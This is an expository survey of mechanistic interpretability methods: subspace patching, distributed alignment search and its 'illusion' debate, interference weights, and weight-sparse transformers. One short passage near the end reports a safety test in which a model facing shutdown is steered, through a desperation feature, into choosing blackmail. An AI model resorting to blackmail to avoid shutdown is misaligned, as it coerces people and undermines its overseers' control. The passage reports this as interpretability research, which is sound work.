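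Researchers rarely know the right subspace in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns it by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher decides what the subspace should represent, such as which of two names comes first, and works out what the model should answer if only that changed. Training adjusts $V$ to make patches produce those answers as often as possible. The share of patches that succeed is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, gradient descent avoids testing a huge number of candidates one by one, and it can find a variable that is spread over many neurons. But the training objective depends only on the output, so it doesn't distinguish between patches that produce the same answer by different routes through the model.

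### A false route from two useless directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching a subspace can give a false answer. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$. No later component reads $a$, which is 1 for one kind of text and −1 for another. A later component reads $b$, which is 0 on every text. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the model's output.

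Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from (1, 0) into (−1, 0). The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). The patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The output changes, because $b$ is now 1. The diagonal combines a direction that varies with the text and a direction that affects the output, but the model never connects the two. Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, which shows that the route is false.

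Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of IOI sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and counted a patch as successful if it made the model prefer the repeated name. They trained one DAS direction in the residual stream after layer 8, and another in the 3,072 neuron activations of layer 8's MLP. Both places are between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but earlier experiments had found no significant role for this MLP.

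The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on its output. The researchers could therefore delete the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions and patch along the rest. In the residual stream, at least one later head reads every direction, so they instead deleted the part that has no effect on the queries of the three main name mover heads.

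| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal. Taking out the part of it that the output matrix ignores removes most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly favours the correct name. There was a direction with an even stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices, so such an effect is not evidence that the MLP learned anything about name order.

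The direction found in the residual stream passes the same test. About 91% of its length lies in the name movers' query subspaces, compared with half for a random vector, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. The direction also worked on names and sentence templates that were not used to train it. The paper recommends searching in the residual stream because everything earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it, while a signal can bypass an MLP.

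They expect to find false directions in most MLPs that sit between two communicating components. In GPT-2 XL, they found MLP directions that change a completion such as "Paris" to "Rome". These directions also stopped working when their ignored parts were removed.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that good explanations can also fail the test. In their example, a small network from the original paper, an input $x$ produces the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The third coordinate clearly seems to carry the signal. But the part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector keeps only 20% of the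 effect.

The 20% figure depends on the vector's length. Patching along a direction requires a unit vector, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one restores the full effect. The false direction in this network, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, also keeps its full effect with the same rescaling, and 40% without it. The test therefore can't pick out the obvious direction in either version, which supports the wider point that a faithful direction may lie partly in a null space. The toy network is an extreme case, though, because its output reads only one direction, while the MLP's output matrix reads 768.

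Wu and colleagues also found the experimental evidence weak. They regard a direction that switches 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, since GPT-2 small solves more than 90% of these sentences. The logit difference can also halve without changing the answer, as when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the difference matters because several components usually share a signal, and three like this one would switch the answer.

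The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may do nothing more than produce the other run's answer, and would probably fail on new facts.

When Wu and colleagues ran DAS, accuracy was 4% in the MLP and 70% in the stream after layer 8, so the two groups agree on where the name-order signal is. They still disagree about how to describe the MLP. In the two-dimensional example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1), gives (0, −1). The activation can therefore be described as holding two real signals that always cancel until a patch separates them. Wu and colleagues would treat this as a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, and the result with random weights supports their view. This disagreement matters less for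 the study of communication, because a component that reads the activation receives nothing from two signals that cancel on every ordinary text.

### When a part does more than the whole

The learned stream direction lowered the logit difference more than the whole stream did. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the two-dimensional example, the diagonals contribute 1 and −1, which add up to 0.

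Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $w$ the gradient of the output. Patching the whole activation has an effect of $w \cdot \Delta$, while the best single direction for that pair has an effect of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot \Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\right)$$

With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, changing the whole vector has an effect of 1, while changing only the direction with the largest effect gives about 1.21. That direction lies midway between $w$ and $\Delta$, so it mixes what affects the output with what varies between the texts. An objective that rewards larger effects will favour such mixtures.

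Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions in six models with up to a billion parameters, at many layers and places in the sentence. With the usual objective, patching the learned direction moved the output significantly further than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, the direction had an effect even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared, so it was largely due to the objective.

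This comparison can't identify a false direction by itself. The stream direction has a larger effect than the whole but still passes the other checks, while the false direction in the three-coordinate network has exactly the same effect as the whole. One also has to check which directions the later components read.

### Activations that never occur in normal use

The patched activation (0, 1) never occurs in an ordinary run of the two-dimensional example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often push activations in real models outside their normal range too. Such a shift is harmless if it does not affect later components, but it can activate pathways the model never normally uses.

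Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested ways to tell the two cases apart. They planted pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't affect normal behaviour. Switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on planted pathways that push individual neurons out of range.

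Measuring how far a patched activation lies from normal ones did not detect these false successes. On the pronoun task, the false successes were on average closer to normal activations than the genuine ones were. A better control was to restrict each later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference remained. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this control scored 0.82 to 1.00 at separating false successes from genuine ones. It usually did much worse when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal.

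In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring only about out-of-range activity, because the same measure caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases with abnormal combinations. When Liu and Chen forced DAS to avoid both the direction it normally finds and one or four of the main directions of variation, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B depended on out-of-range activity. A search that can't use the model's usual directions may well find an artificial route instead.

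### Backups and directions that nothing reads

Ablation can miss a real channel if other components compensate. Suppose a head adds 5 to a logit, and a backup head adds 4 only when the first is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the logit by just 1. Holding the backup at its original output during the ablation, or ablating both heads, shows the full effect of 5.

The name movers in GPT-2 small are known to have backups, and Wang's freezing experiments suggest that head 4.11 does too. Backups also complicate Liu and Chen's control, because later components may compensate when researchers restrict a neuron's range.

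Information can also be present without affecting the model's output. In the two-dimensional example, a classifier could identify the kind of text perfectly from $a$, which no later component reads. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a real case from Konrad and colleagues, in which a linear classifier can detect moral framing in a language model's activations. The direction the classifier uses has no measurable effect on the model's moral judgements and is nearly perpendicular to the direction that determines them.

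As a control, researchers can patch along the classifier's direction exactly as found. Training the direction further to increase its effect may turn it into a false diagonal.

### Newer tests of task information

One safeguard is to choose a subspace without using the effect of patching it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces whose contents are as independent as possible. This criterion would rule out the false diagonal, because the coordinates along the two diagonals are always equal on ordinary texts.

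In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also chose their subspace without training on patching effects. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new query. At layer 30, near the end of the model, they looked for directions in the stream that vary together with the unembedding vectors of the correct answers. In their main test, this gave a subspace with 73 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

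They then patched activations from runs with good examples into runs without usable ones.

| Part patched | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole stream | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| None, with good examples in the prompt | 66.0% | 100% |

They also took subjects that appear in two relations and replaced the activation for one relation with the one for the other. Swapping only the learned subspace made the model follow the new relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for one learned from an unrelated task. In Qwen2.5-7B, 45 of 3,584 dimensions recovered 83.7% of the accuracy gap. The result was weaker when Llama had to infer from examples whether to translate into French or Spanish. In that task, 92 dimensions recovered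 40.5%, though the rest of the stream recovered only 1%.

The controls make it unlikely that just any change of this size would have worked. But they don't show that the subspace holds the task rather than the answer, because Tang and colleagues found the subspace from the answers' unembedding vectors. Swapping relations for the same subject doesn't show this either, because if the query is about France, the inserted part could represent "give the language" or simply "French". A better test would insert the part from a query about France's language into a query about Japan's capital. If the part holds the task, the model should answer "Japanese".

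The rest of the stream also contains useful information. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues split the change that examples make to the activation into the part inside the subspace and the remainder, and added each to a run with no examples. With 12 examples, the subspace part gave an accuracy of about 66% and the remainder gave 58%, while the full model reached 75%.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) provides a better test of specificity. Removing one subspace harmed tasks that were common in training but largely spared tasks outside the training distribution. Removing a second, nearly perpendicular subspace showed the opposite pattern, and removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. General damage to the model should harm both kinds of task, so it can't easily explain these results.

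### What a convincing test must show

A test of a channel between two components must first show that, in ordinary runs, the writer's output along the proposed directions varies with the information in question. The test should then use only values and combinations of values that occur in those runs. Removing the part of the change that the reader's weights ignore should leave most of the effect.

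The intervention should change only what this writer sends to this reader, because editing the stream itself affects every later component. Removing the signal should weaken the expected behaviour when researchers hold backup components at their original outputs. Inserting the signal from another text should make the reader respond as researchers predicted. Researchers should also send the reader the writer's whole output from that text. If the chosen part has a larger effect than the whole output, they shouldn't count the excess as evidence.

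Random subspaces are a weak baseline, so the comparison should also include subspaces of the same size that the same procedure finds for other tasks. The result should hold on new words and sentence forms, and removing the subspace should not impair performance on unrelated tasks.

For the name-order signal in GPT-2 small, several studies together meet most of these demands. They identify the heads that write and read the signal, and they change the reading heads' attention by setting the signal by hand. Tang and colleagues use a much larger model and stronger controls for the choice of subspace, but they don't identify which components write to or read from their subspace.

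## Does a large virtual weight mean that two parts communicate?

Testing one channel properly takes many experiments, and even a small model has millions of possible connections. Reading the connections directly from the virtual weights would be much faster, and would be especially useful for transcoder features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. But two features can have a large virtual weight between them and never affect each other on real text. Such *interference weights* are useless or even harmful to the model, and exist because many connections share the few dimensions of the residual stream.

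### Why unwanted connections are unavoidable

Suppose an early layer has three features, a later layer has three more, and each later feature should read only its counterpart. In a three-dimensional stream, the early features can write in perpendicular directions, and all other virtual weights can be zero. Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so the most even arrangement spaces them 120 degrees apart. If each later feature reads along the direction its counterpart writes, the virtual weights are

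$$V = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each of the six unwanted weights is half the size of a wanted one.

The same thing happens whenever features outnumber dimensions. Suppose $n$ early features each have a virtual weight of 1 with their counterpart, in a stream of $d$ dimensions. The diagonal of $V$ adds up to $n$, so its singular values add up to at least $n$. Since $V$ has rank at most $d$, no more than $d$ of them are nonzero, and therefore

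$$\|V\|_F^2 \ge \frac{n^2}{d}$$

The wanted weights account for only $n$ of this total. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the squares of the 9,900 unwanted weights must add up to at least 400, so their typical size is at least 0.2.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network of this size to reproduce its input, twice, with different random seeds. The wanted weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the unwanted weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

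Training tolerates unwanted connections when they rarely matter. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) measures the interference between two features as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the directions the features write in, and $z_i$ and $z_j$ are their activations. If the features are never active together, the second factor is zero, and their directions can overlap at no cost. The paper finds that training one kind of sparse autoencoder pushes features towards perpendicular directions only if they are active together. So we should expect some of the largest overlaps to be between features that never occur in the same context.

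Interference weights are hard to remove because they are not always small. In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and wanted connections of varying strength, Olah and colleagues found that wanted and unwanted weights overlapped in size. They point to the same overlap in an earlier one-layer language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text.

### Correcting for features that are never active together

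Ameisen and colleagues looked for unused virtual weights in their 18-layer model. They sampled 1,000 features from circuits for addition, computed all their virtual weights, and checked about 150 million tokens to see which connected features were ever active together. For many of the smallest weights, fewer than 10% of the connected pairs were ever active together. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson later attributed this result to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the published analysis used the smaller 18-layer model.

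A connection may matter only on rare tokens that the sample missed, so not seeing the writer and reader active together doesn't prove that the weight between them is interference. Negative weights are even harder to judge, because a writer that strongly inhibits a reader would keep the two from being active together.

Ameisen and colleagues describe two corrections that multiply each virtual weight by a measure of joint activity. For a writer with activation $a_i$ and a reader with activation $a_j$, the *expected residual attribution* (ERA) and its *target-weighted* version (TWERA) are

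$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij} \qquad\qquad V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 if the reader is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the writer's average direct contribution to the reader, counting only tokens where the reader is active. TWERA gives more weight to tokens where the reader is strongly active, because weak activations often have mixed meanings.

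For example, suppose a reader has an activation of 1 on 10 of 1,000 tokens, and the writer has an activation of 2 on 8 of those 10. If the virtual weight is 0.5, ERA is 0.016 × 0.5 = 0.008 and TWERA is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. A second reader with a virtual weight of 3 scores zero on both measures if it is never active when the writer is.

One feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connect it to unrelated features. Ranking the connections by TWERA removed many of the unrelated features and kept a similar game-name feature and one about ultimate frisbee.

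However, TWERA also gives high scores to many extremely small virtual weights because the features they connect are often active together. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes, the results depend on the dataset, so the method isn't purely weight-based. It also misses inhibition, since a writer that always switches off a reader is never active at the same time as that reader.

Another option is to restrict the analysis to a narrow subject. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on two-digit addition problems, most of the connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connect to features for answers ending in 5.

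### Every virtual weight in a one-layer model

TWERA relies on activity inside the model and does not measure whether a connection improves predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson tested this directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their one-layer transformer has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's errors back to keep the outputs the same. The resulting 331 million virtual weights fall into six groups.

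| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit, directly | 21 million |
| Token or position to logit, through a head | 84 million |
| Token or position to feature, directly | 21 million |
| Token or position to feature, through a head | 84 million |
| Feature to logit | 17 million |
| Query token or position to key token or position | 105 million |

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight:

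$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contribution to each logit, and the variance is taken over tokens, weighted by the model's output probabilities $p$. Adding the same amount to every logit has a variance of zero, as it should, because softmax ignores such a change. For a weight $w$ that affects only logit $j$, the formula becomes

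$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the writer's activation. Suppose the writer has an activation of 1 on 1% of tokens. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.3 in those places has an effectiveness of 0.0042. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of only 0.000008. The second weight is twice as large but about 500 times less effective, because other parts of the model make its token very unlikely.

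*Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so it is positive for useful weights and negative for harmful ones. For a weight to a single logit, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}(j \text{ is the next token})\Big]$$

For a positive weight, the first term is negative whenever the writer is active, because the weight lowers the probability of other tokens. The second term makes up for this only when $j$ is the next token.

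### Large weights that harm, and large weights that help

The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the answer is "IN", whose largest direct virtual weight to any logit is the one to "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so the second term of the helpfulness formula is always zero and the weight can only worsen the model's predictions.

The large weight from "IN" to "utions" does little harm, because it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capital letters. Turner and colleagues attribute the large weight to the shortage of dimensions, since there would be no reason to make it large if training could set each virtual weight separately. The example involves only tokens and logits,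 so a badly chosen transcoder feature can't explain it.

Other large weights are helpful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest virtual weights promote an East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens in Latin script. Sorting these weights by effectiveness changes little. But another feature responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, and its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. These weights are harmful and ineffective, so sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some other harmful weights stay near the top.

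A large weight can also be misleading because another route cancels its effect. One feature is active mainly on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive inputs come from position vectors. Position information also reaches the feature through attention. As the position changes, the changes in the two contributions nearly cancel, so their sum stays roughly constant and supplies at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active.

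Line breaks have only a weak positive weight to this feature, while spaces and similar tokens have strong negative ones. Turner and colleagues found that the feature's main signal comes through attention, from earlier tokens that are typical of code. Because of the negative weights, the feature needs more input from attention to activate on other kinds of whitespace, so it activates mainly on line breaks. These negative weights are among the feature's most effective and helpful inputs.

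### How many of the weights matter?

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to span the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, as expected. Those in the middle were some helpful and some harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. For each kind of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

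They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats. Removing 70% of the weights raised it by only 0.011 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.070. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. But performance dropped sharply when they kept only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters.

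In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. This figure alone is weak evidence that the weights help, because random noise would also make about half the measured effects positive. But even after excluding effects too small to distinguish from zero, tens of percent of the weights were helpful. This is consistent with being able to remove 70% of the weights with little loss of performance, because most helpful weights help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total help, and 13.6% provide 99%.

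Even 2.4% of 331 million is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Removing interference therefore doesn't reduce this model to a short list of connections. The estimates come from removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) addresses this problem in a toy model with 128 × 128 virtual weights by learning which weights to keep as a group. Setting the others to zero lowered the network's loss, which is direct evidence that interference weights can collectively harm performance. The method has not yet produced the same improvement on the virtual weights of a trained language model.

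Unusual inputs could activate a weight that does nothing on ordinary text. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think it likely that alignment research can mostly ignore these weights, but are "not fully convinced".

### Do a feature's connections predict its effects?

If corrected virtual weights describe real communication, they should help predict what happens when researchers change a feature. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) using *steering*, which means strengthening or suppressing a feature while the model runs.

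In one example, the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two active features were both apparently about the word "green", but suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. This difference was explained by their strongest connections to later features, ranked by TWERA. The first feature connected to features for naming colours, and the second to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

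They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to change the answer, and varied the information it received. In the table, 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
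|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the directly promoted tokens did, but even the best result is far from reliable. Ten groups are also a small sample, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the virtual weights from that of the co-activation statistics in TWERA. Ranking later features by co-activation alone would show how much the weights add.

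Goel and colleagues also report a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 faces shutdown and usually refuses to blackmail anyone. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting a role in acting on desperation rather than describing it. Strengthening that feature, but not the others, made the model choose blackmail.

### Another basis may be sparser

Turner and colleagues suspect that the large number of helpful weights comes partly from the units they chose. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end French words makes each of 1,000 tokens that begin French words more likely. Describing this simple rule token by token takes a million weights, all of them helpful. With a single unit for "a French word has just ended", it takes only 2,000, one for each token that activates the unit and one for each token the unit promotes.

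They haven't found such a basis for their model. One possible approach is to split the weight matrices themselves into simple pieces, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has tested whether this method separates wanted connections from interference in a model where researchers know which is which.

Olah and colleagues also question the assumption that a model's mechanisms add up to its weights. Suppose a network has to double two features that are never active together, and it stores one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers along a single dimension. One weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, the weights would add up to 4, which is wrong for both features.

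### Training a model to have few connections

Researchers can also train for sparse connections from the start instead of removing interference afterwards. In *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, Drori (2025) learned a mask for the virtual weights between features in Pythia-70M, with a penalty for each connection kept. Unlike TWERA, a mask can keep inhibitory connections. Many of the remaining connections looked interpretable, but the features reconstructed the model's activations poorly and many were never active. Drori doubted that the result gave much more insight than looking at the largest virtual weights of ordinary features.

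The features may also misrepresent the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with known circuits to show that these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. The outputs still match, but the virtual weights describe connections that the original model doesn't use.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided transcoders by making the transformer itself sparse. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads and writes only a few coordinates of the stream. If a stream had 2,000 coordinates, and each neuron read two and wrote two, chosen at random, only about 0.2% of the virtual weights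 between neurons would be nonzero. Rotating the stream would make many of the zero weights nonzero, so the stream's coordinates are strongly privileged in these models.

Leo Gao's *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes this as a straightforward way to ensure that a model has no interference weights. The main drawback is that sparse models are very inefficient to train and run. The researchers had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They have preliminary results from training a sparse model to imitate an existing dense one.

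To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues removed as many parts of a model as they could while keeping its loss on the task low. Averaged over 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In it, one neuron detects an opening quote and another distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the quote and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

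Most weights in these models still lack a simple description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed individual MLP weights and had a language model write a rule for when each one matters. They counted a rule as good if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. They found such rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model. The figure was 1.5% in a dense version of the second model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M.

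The small circuits also may not show how the full model works. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on sparse models trained on simple stories. It found a circuit of about 30 parts for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The circuit's accuracy was above 95%, although the full model had never learned this task. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed only about 10 parts, but its attention head attended equally to every token. In the full model, the same head attended strongly to the name.

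Drori also tested circuits on sentences with two names, where the pronoun had to match the first. The sentences used to find the circuits always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could produce the right pronoun by favoring the one that didn't fit the second name. On new sentences with two men or two women, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero.

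These failures come from the procedure that extracts the circuits, and Drori says they are not evidence against sparse training itself. Drori set removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values, which may produce larger but more faithful circuits.
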